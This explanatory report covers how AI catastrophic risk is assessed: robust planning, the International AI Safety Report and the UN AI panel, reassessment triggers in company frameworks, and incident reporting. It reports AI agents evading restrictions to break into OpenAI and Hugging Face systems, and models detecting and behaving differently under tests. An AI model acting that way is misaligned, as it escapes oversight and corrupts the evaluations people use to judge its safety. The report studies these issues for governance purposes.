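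Anderson and Zachary suggest a partial remedy. Planners who can't give exact probabilities may still agree that an extreme future is no more likely than the ordinary version of it. The fifth future then has at most half of the combined probability of the two fast, hostile futures. Screening's highest expected regret is therefore (30 + 80) ÷ 2 = 55, which is below 60, so this modest judgement about relative likelihood is enough to make screening the better choice again.

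The list of policies considered can also affect which ones minimax regret selects. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects, X, Y and Z, in which the rule selects only Y. If Z is no longer available, the rule selects both X and Y, even though it had not selected Z before. A company could exploit this by proposing a project it never expects to build. Planners should therefore check whether removing each rejected option changes their choice.

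Using thousands of futures makes it harder for one analyst to control the result, but readers can mistake the counts for probabilities. If a plan succeeds in 1,200 of 1,600 futures, they may take this to mean it has a 75% chance of success, which would be true only if every future were equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad think that counting futures in this way may implicitly reintroduce probabilities. They offer a possible defence for methods that compare plans across many sets of probabilities, but find the objection harder to answer when analysts simply count futures.

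When probabilities cannot be trusted, analysts can best use possible futures mainly to find weaknesses in a plan. One realistic future in which the plan fails is informative even if nobody knows how likely it is. Critics of the plan should be able to add their own futures, and analysts should publish any futures they reject. Robalino and Lempert ended their study by searching a wider set of assumptions for counterexamples to their conclusions, and found no plausible ones.

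### Are robust plans too costly or too timid?

A plan that has to work in every future may be expensive in most of them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the economy and the climate, notes that choosing the policy with the best worst outcome is often too conservative. Minimax regret is less extreme, because a disaster that is equally bad under every policy does not affect the choice. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures. As expected, average costs were lower with minimax regret, but the difference was only about 4% and the problems were artificial.

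Robust plans can also call for bold government action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies robust decision making across different models of the climate and the economy, and finds that it favours faster cuts in emissions. When delay could lead to very large losses in some futures, a cautious planner may have to act sooner.

Adaptive plans can reduce the cost further. Suppose the government in the biosecurity example spends $5 billion on factory designs and contracts while relying on shared screening. Its losses rise by $5 billion in three of the four futures, but in the fast, hostile future they fall from $110 billion to $90 billion. The worst regret falls from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the government avoids paying for national defences it may never need. This works only if the government keeps the designs up to date and builds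 the factories when the agreed signs appear.

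## How quickly can international scientific panels report?

International scientific panels have taken from about two months to seven years to report, and much of the difference comes from how many people check and approve the text. A panel reads the existing research, judges how far to trust it, and writes a joint account of where experts agree and differ. This matters for plans that depend on agreed signs, which work only if governments accept that a sign has appeared. Governments are more likely to accept it if scientists from many countries have examined the evidence together.

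### Why climate reports take years

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual model for international scientific panels. Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes its procedure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help define the questions. Scientists then assess the evidence and write drafts, which governments review before approving a summary for policymakers. A full cycle takes six to seven years. A similar panel on biodiversity takes about three.

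The long cycle allows extensive review, and a government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to dismiss the findings later. But the approval process also gives governments a chance to obstruct, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder to reach as climate change has become more politicised.

A cycle of this length would be too slow for AI. A panel that started work on AI in January 2020 and followed the same timetable would have finished in 2026, and the questions it answered would have been ones that governments chose almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

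### The International AI Safety Report

The countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a faster assessment, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, and the first edition came out in January 2025. About 30 governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominate representatives to an advisory panel, but they do not approve the text. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and had full discretion over its content.

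In October 2025 the writers published a shorter "Key Update" without waiting for the second edition. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, models that reason step by step before answering were new in January, and their importance was uncertain. By October, developers were training all major general-purpose models to reason this way. Since the start of the year, the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to 25%, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%.

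The update also revised the account of the risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra safeguards because the models could provide information about dangerous weapons. The companies could neither show that these models were dangerous nor rule it out. In one study, the share of known software flaws that leading models could exploit at the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Some models could also detect when they were being tested and changed their behaviour, which makes test results harder to trust. Overall effects on employment were still limited, however, and models succeeded at fewer than 40% of tasks in realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service.

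Much of the progress had come without larger training runs. A regulation that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them would miss such improvements.

Another reason Bengio and colleagues thought a yearly report too slow was that people get used to new capabilities quickly. Abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates". Readers who forget the starting point will find it hard to judge the rate of change.

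A second Key Update in November 2025 covered how companies and governments were managing the risks, and the second full edition followed in February 2026. Only the October update reassessed capabilities, so the two updates shortened the longest wait for a new capability assessment by only about three months, from about twelve to nine. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can handle grows almost sixfold in nine months. Individual figures went out of date even faster. The best FrontierMath score was 40.7% by the end of December, so the October update's figure was out of date in less than three months.

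### The UN's panel and its first report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries (Shein, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, 2026). The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026).

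The panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The whole process took about ten months, and the panel had no members for more than half of that time. Because members serve three-year terms, the next reports will not need a new round of nominations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) drafted its report in about three months, with more than 60 online meetings and a three-day meeting in person. Members had to agree broadly with the text but did not have to endorse every point, so a single objection could not hold up publication. Governments could not approve or reject the findings, although the General Assembly heard a briefing on the panel on 19 June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary*, 2026). The panel also postponed wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. It met its deadline, the start of the UN's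 first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 July.

The report covers seven areas in 58 pages, including the economy, human rights, child safety and security, so it could treat few areas in depth. The human rights group Manushya Foundation called the report, which has 386 references, a "citation collage". That is harsh, since a panel whose job is to summarise research ought to cite a lot of it, and the panel is open about what it cannot establish. For example, it writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

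The General Assembly limited the panel's mandate to non-military matters, so its work excludes autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear forces. This is a larger gap for anyone assessing global catastrophic risk.

Some of the report is already out of date. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. By November, METR's estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months, below that range.

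### When clear evidence comes too late

The central difficulty for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is what it calls an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the chance to act may have passed by the time that evidence is clear, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Governments that act early may spend money on a danger that never appears or restrict something useful, but if they wait, the harm may already have happened or the technology may have spread too far to control.

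The report's findings on mental health are one example. At least 24% of American adults use AI chatbots for therapy or companionship, and this use has grown much faster than the evidence on its safety. Plaintiffs now allege in court that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal users led to deaths. Regulators can still learn from these cases and protect later users, but they might not be able to do so after a global catastrophe.

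Faster panels can relieve only part of the dilemma, because they summarise research that others must do first. Suppose researchers need 12 months to study a new capability, a panel needs 12 months to report on their work, and a government needs 18 months to pass a law. Cutting the panel's share to two months would be worthwhile, but it would only reduce the total from 42 months to 32, about three-quarters of the original delay.

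Better access to AI companies' data might save more time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. The panel describes ways to get evidence sooner, such as tracking how systems behave after release and testing them in settings closer to real use, but it recommends no particular law.

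A government cannot use the dilemma to decide when to act. If weak evidence were always a reason to act at once, it would justify restricting almost any new technology. The case for acting early is stronger when the response takes a long time to prepare and is easy to reverse, as with the factory designs and contracts in the biosecurity example. It is weaker when the response is expensive and permanent and better evidence is likely soon.

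### How the panel assessed an incident within weeks

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a thematic brief about it on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after the activity ended.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported quickly partly by using existing material. Its page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists disclosures by two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. The panel also kept its conclusions narrow. It separated what had happened from what more capable agents might do later, gave no probability or date for a severe loss of human control, and made no recommendations. Instead, it reviewed methods from fields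 such as aviation and nuclear power that governments might adapt. Leaving out probabilities must have made agreement easier, since experts disagree about them so widely, but it also gives assessors no figure to use in a risk estimate.

The panel labelled the brief an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updated versions with the earlier ones listed below them, as a good living database does. This is a sensible way to publish quickly, but it depends on readers returning for the later versions. The panel released the first version as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, when it was likely to get the most attention.

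The evidence was also limited. OpenAI had engaged METR to examine the models' behaviour, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explains that METR's review would be brief and answer specific questions rather than search fully for root causes. Waiting another month would have helped the panel only if someone had produced better evidence in that time.

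Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the incident mainly as a failure to align AI models with human intentions, when it should have examined the company's oversight and legal liability. The objection is partly fair. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel did say that the immediate lesson was a neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it described the agents' adoption of their own goals as the more serious concern. Someone who cares most about preventing the next break-in could reasonably rank the two the other way.

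Tucker and colleagues raised this publicly 15 days after publication, but outside reviewers might have raised it beforehand. Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar complaint in July in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, which criticised the preliminary report for defining AI without mentioning the people who build it. Review after publication can replace some of the review that a fast panel skips, but only if the panel answers its critics and changes the text when they are right.

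### What a fast panel gives up

| Publication | Time taken | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Climate panel's assessments | Six to seven years per cycle | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary |
| Biodiversity panel's assessments | About three years per cycle | The same |
| International AI Safety Report | About a year between editions | Nominate advisers |
| UN AI panel's preliminary report | About four months from the first meeting | Appoint the members |
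| UN AI panel's first brief | Seven to twelve weeks after the incident | Appoint the members |

These times are not strictly comparable, because a climate assessment covers far more research than a brief about one incident. Even so, both AI bodies saved time by skipping government approval of the text.

That has a political drawback. Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the UN panel was run, while richer countries firmly opposed any government influence. Both positions have merit, because governments can suppress inconvenient findings but can also ignore a report they had no part in. The American vote against the panel's members is a particular problem because the panel's findings matter most in the United States, which by the panel's own figures has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI computing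 clusters.

A panel that is independent of governments may still have ties to companies. Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that anybody changed a finding, and excluding industry members would cut out some of the people who know the technology best. But when fewer outsiders have checked the text, readers have to rely more on the members' judgement.

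Rules on conflicts of interest would help. For the climate and biodiversity panels, a body of all member states sets these rules and the procedures for preparing and approving reports. The General Assembly could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and passed a vague resolution that did not say how the panel's rules would be made. This let the panel start sooner but left a dispute to be settled later.

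A short review adds little to the time it takes to write a brief. Giving five outside experts, including a lawyer and a specialist in corporate safety, ten days to read the panel's September text would have lengthened the process by less than a fifth. The panel could reserve longer reviews for claims where an error would do serious harm, such as an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. For a statement that certain agents broke into certain systems, good records matter more than a year of debate.

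The panel seems likely to keep publishing at both speeds. By 20 November it had issued another brief, on the skills, data and institutions that countries need to benefit from AI, according to the UN Innovation Network's library entry, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

### Are two panels better than one?

The two bodies overlap considerably. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Both summarise published research, and both use METR's work on the length of tasks that AI can handle. The UN panel also cites the safety report as a source for the evidence dilemma. An assessor who treated their agreement as independent confirmation would count much of the same evidence twice.

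The safety report focuses on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and can go into more technical detail. The UN panel also covers benefits, inequality between countries and languages that AI handles poorly, and its members come from every region. A health ministry in a country that had no part in the safety report may be more willing to use an assessment from a panel whose members its government helped appoint.

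A second report can also expose errors in the first. Bengio and colleagues put the best FrontierMath score at the start of 2025 at about 10%, while the UN panel gives 19% for January 2025. For Humanity's Last Exam, the starting figures are about 5% and 8% respectively. Different versions of the tests or different model settings may explain the gaps. The gaps matter little compared with the later rise to 88% on FrontierMath, but two bodies with a shared leader should be able to agree on a starting figure, or at least explain why theirs differ.

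Duplication mainly burdens the experts, because the same small group of specialists may have to write or review both panels' reports. The panels could avoid much of that work by sharing one set of figures and interpreting it separately. Sharing figures would make errors harder to spot, so someone outside both panels would need to check them.

They could also coordinate their dates. If the safety report appears each February and the UN report each May, readers will wait up to nine months for the next full assessment. The average wait after an event at a random time will be

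(3² + 9²) ÷ (2 × 12) = 3.75 months,

compared with six months for a single annual report. Spacing the two reports six months apart would cut the average only to three months, but it would also cut the longest wait from nine months to six, without anyone having to write faster.

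## What should trigger a new assessment before the next one is due?

Even if two panels space their reports well, a new danger may appear the week after one comes out. A trigger lets assessors respond before the next edition, but only if it is specific. A promise to reassess "if the situation changes significantly" is too vague, because nobody can tell when it applies or who has to act on it.

### How to build a trigger

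A usable trigger has an indicator that somebody measures, a threshold, a margin for delay, a named person who must act, and a deadline. Suppose an energy department worries that AI could help attackers shut down the power grid. Its trigger might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of known flaws in grid equipment that the best available AI model can exploit at the first attempt |
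| Threshold | 40% |
| Margin | 20 points below the level at which officials think attacks would outpace repairs |
| Person | The department's chief risk assessor, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | Start a review within five working days and issue a new estimate within 30 days |

To set the margin, officials start from the level they want to avoid and subtract the change they expect while they test, review and respond:

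threshold = dangerous level − yearly change × years of delay.

If the dangerous level is 60%, the indicator rises by 20 points a year, and the whole response takes a year, the threshold is 40%. If the indicator began rising by 40 points a year, the threshold would drop to 20%. Officials therefore need to check the rate of change at every test, because a faster rise may mean they should already have acted.

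The named person needs the authority to start a review without permission from anyone whose work it might delay. Missing data should also trigger a review. Otherwise, a department could avoid one by postponing a test.

### False alarms and late alarms

Test results are noisy, so an alarm can come too early or too late. Suppose each result in the grid example falls within 10 points of the true figure 95% of the time. When the true figure reaches 40%, about half the tests will give a lower reading, so a department that waits for a reading of 40% may well start late. To be 95% sure of a timely alarm from a single test, it would have to act on any reading of about 32% or higher.

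That alarm would tend to come about five months earlier than necessary. It would come even earlier if the department tested often, because each test is another chance of a misleadingly high reading. Averaging four independent tests halves the error, so the department could wait for an average of 36%, and the alarm would come only about two and a half months early.

A sensitive trigger can be worth its cost even if most of its alarms are false. If a full review costs $1 million and a timely warning of a real danger saves $50 million, a review is worthwhile when the chance of real danger is above 2%. At 2%, 49 of every 50 alarms are false. However, after that many false alarms, people may not take the next one seriously.

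A quick check before the full review can reduce the cost of false alarms. If each check costs $10,000 and one analyst can dismiss nine in ten false alarms this way, the cost of 49 false alarms falls from $49 million to about $5.4 million. The saving is worthwhile only if the analyst very rarely dismisses a real danger.

### What AI companies promise

AI developers have written many of the existing triggers for reassessing catastrophic risk into their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage the worst dangers from their models. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported every score with quotations from the framework,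 their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

They recommend pairing each indicator of risk with an indicator of control. For example, if a model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the company's safeguards must block a stated share of dangerous requests. A company that can't meet the control threshold should pause development or release until it can. The thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous capabilities may emerge unexpectedly.

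The real policies fell far short of this, scoring from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the gap is not due to unsolved technical problems.

Several of the weaknesses concern the basic parts of a trigger. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, often without making clear who would decide. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Some companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

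Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They concentrated on dangers they had already named, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and did not define a process for detecting others. Such a process matters most after release, when an unchanged model can become more dangerous because users build better tools around it or find ways past its safeguards. Without one, a company has no newly detected dangers to add to its risk models, however often it revises them.

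The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Scoring also involves judgement, and several companies have probably revised their policies since. Still, vague promises are hard for regulators to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, but the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Violations of a precise framework are easier to detect, so the law may encourage companies to write vague ones.

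Company triggers sometimes lead to action. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company still released the model broadly, but initially limited its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

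Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is among the triggers that outsiders have scrutinized most. If AI doubles the pace of progress, developers may need safeguards in one year that they expected to finish in two.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do the whole job, and asked for more leading indicators, which change early enough to give a warning.

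Anthropic updated the threshold before its next report, in August. Its whole policy was changing quickly, with new versions taking effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July, each with a marked-up comparison (Anthropic, 2026). Readers need to see what changed to tell a sensible correction from a retreat, and SaferAI's researchers had found companies weakening their commitments without explaining why.

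*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet the current threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did before. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. The company must act if it comes to "observe or expect" such a doubling, so it does not have to wait for proof.

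In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. "About two" would have been a better summary, since nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold.

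METR then studied the months that followed. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff interviewed Anthropic researchers and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

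The main published measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the factor was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply because the same data can put the company on either side of it.

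Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also explains why the speed of individual researchers is a poor substitute for the speed of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power, so doubling the total might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

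2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times.

Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps 10 times, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are close, but the agreement is fragile because staff voted with emoji reactions and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumed weights. An assessor who mistook the 12 for the pace of progress would overstate that pace sixfold.

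Outsiders can't check most of the most important evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative. The company explained that the details could help its competitors speed up their own work. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger the threshold is meant to warn about. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting its trade secrets, and readers have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence.

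On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The statements are consistent because the first concerns a single model, while the second concerns where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the filing's statement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

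Acting on expectations was right for this hazard, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research has taken place. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. But expectations can be hard to prove wrong, and Anthropic does not state in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It could give an auditor its forecasts now, with a digital fingerprint to show that nobody changes them, and let the auditor report later on how accurate they were.

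The company's obligations once it meets the threshold are less clear. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from insiders (including AI systems), and test its models more thoroughly. It also sets out stronger measures for the whole industry, which the company will not commit to adopting alone. In the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". Amodei (2026) later announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. A stronger trigger would have fixed the response and its deadline in advance, when the company did not yet know how burdensome they would be.

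### When a model recognises the test

Many company triggers depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. This doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour because it suspected a test, but the suspicion makes a good result harder to interpret.

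Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Their test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, that chance falls to about 1%. But if a dangerous model detects the test and suppresses its dangerous behaviour half of the time, the test catches it only 45% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%.

A failed test is still a good reason to reassess. Because a passed test is a weaker reason to wait, an institution also needs triggers that do not depend on tests, such as an agent evading its restrictions during ordinary work. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents as separate parts of oversight. Assessors could set a trigger for each, though monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve.

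### The cryptography warning of 2026

Tests of what a model can discover are easier to interpret when the model succeeds, because experts can check the discovery itself. In July 2026, researchers used an Anthropic model to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods, though neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher.

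More serious discoveries followed. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the same period, Anthropic published unrelated results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. The two sets of findings are easy to confuse because the official responses overlapped:

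| Date in 2026 | Unpublished weaknesses in current cryptography | Published results on lattice cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Before December | Both companies find weaknesses and privately warn the US government | An internal Anthropic model finds the results |
| 30 November | | Anthropic publishes four papers, and a panel of cryptographers gives its first assessment |
| 2 December | US agencies announce the discoveries and call for a faster switch to post-quantum standards | |
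| 3 December | | The US standards agency, NIST, reaffirms its confidence in its standards |
| 5 December | The companies confirm that the warning referred to their findings and bring forward their own switch | |

Outside experts reviewed both the new attack and the unpublished weaknesses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the US post-quantum standards, but expected the attack to improve. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed, after a briefing from the US, that the discovery of the unpublished weaknesses was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

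A trigger's margin has to allow for the time it takes to check a result. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. A subtler result, such as the one on AES, is much harder to verify. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert may have to confirm that the theorem means what its authors intended.

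The official warnings were not easy to interpret either. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two US statements from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described "a significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information secret. Both could be true if the danger is large but some way off. A warning that included a likely timeframe would have been more useful to anyone deciding how fast to act.

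The response could be quick because post-quantum standards already existed. NIST had published its first in August 2024, and they rest on different mathematics from the methods with the newly found weaknesses. The switch to them was also under way, and in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, Green called this the ideal moment for AI to become good at breaking codes. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish sooner.

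Some of this was luck, since governments had prepared the new standards to defend against quantum computers, not AI. The lattice results are also a reason not to rely on one replacement, because the main post-quantum standards use lattices. For most other hazards in a global catastrophic risk assessment, such as an engineered pathogen, no tested replacement is ready for wider use.

Nobody outside the companies and the governments they briefed can tell how well the private warning worked. The companies have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries as well as the methods, so outsiders can't measure how long the government took to respond. The companies could publish the dates once systems are safe, because the dates would reveal much less than the methods. An assessor who had treated July's results as a trigger would have begun reassessing the risk four months before the official warning,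 without needing any secret information.

### Reporting accidents and near misses

Companies and governments can agree to share warnings, but an assessor can't rely on goodwill to learn of every incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report some incidents, and its code of practice sets deadlines for those that sign it. California's SB 53 also requires some reports from developers of the most advanced models. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976, including reports of near misses.

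| | EU | California | NASA's aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people report | Serious harm or a serious security breach | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Any safety problem, including near misses |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties |
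| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | NASA, which removes names |

The AI rules mostly apply after serious harm, which is too late for the worst risks. California's deception category comes closest to covering near misses. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That last condition leaves much to the developer's judgement. The break-in by AI agents that the UN panel examined in September injured nobody, so California might not require a developer to report a similar incident.

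A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake to NASA can usually avoid a penalty, as long as the mistake did not involve a crime or an accident. NASA is not the regulator, so pilots have less reason to fear it. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, enough for analysts to notice, before anyone crashes, that several crews have misread the same instruction. As with the public databases of AI incidents, the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, but a single report can reveal a danger that nobody had considered.

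A similar system for AI would give assessors some of the information about unknown risks that company frameworks lack. Engineers could report that an agent had bypassed a safeguard or that a monitor had missed something, even if no harm followed. An independent body would remove the names and alert other developers. A single report of a new kind of failure could then be enough to trigger a review.

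Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a detailed report might identify the company and even the team. The independent body could hold such reports until it had several similar ones, but that would delay the warning. It would probably have to send urgent reports to assessors in confidence and publish the details later.

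## How should research be governed while its risks are uncertain?

Incident reports come in only once people are using a technology, when it may already be hard to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can steer it fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have built factories, customers depend on the products, and any change is slow and expensive. The UN panel's evidence dilemma about AI is a version of this problem.

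Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve it. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes. Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of proving harmful. Restricting it now would cost $5 billion in lost benefits, while restricting it after the harm is clear would cost $80 billion, including the damage already done. Waiting has an expected cost of

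0.1 × 80 = $8 billion,

so the government should restrict the technology now. If the chance of harm were below about 6% (5 ÷ 80), waiting would be cheaper. But suppose $1 billion of monitoring and safeguards would cut the cost of a late restriction to $30 billion. Waiting would then cost 1 + 0.1 × 30 = $4 billion, which is less than either of the other choices. This works only if a late restriction is still possible. If the harm would be worldwide and permanent, no safeguard may bring the cost down far enough.

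### Ways around the dilemma

Anticipatory governance means considering a technology's possible uses and harms while it is still in the laboratory, and involving researchers, funders and the public in steering it. Horizon scans and role-play exercises can help. The approach gives governments more time to act, but early judgements can be far too optimistic or far too pessimistic.

Another response is to write a review date into the rules. A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule, which stays in force if they fail to do so. A sunset clause ends the rule unless somebody renews it. Sunset clauses are better at removing outdated restrictions, but letting protection against a catastrophic hazard lapse because a legislature didn't act in time would be dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has a review clause that requires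 an update where necessary at least every four years. That is a long interval for a field that increasingly uses AI, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT only about four years ago.

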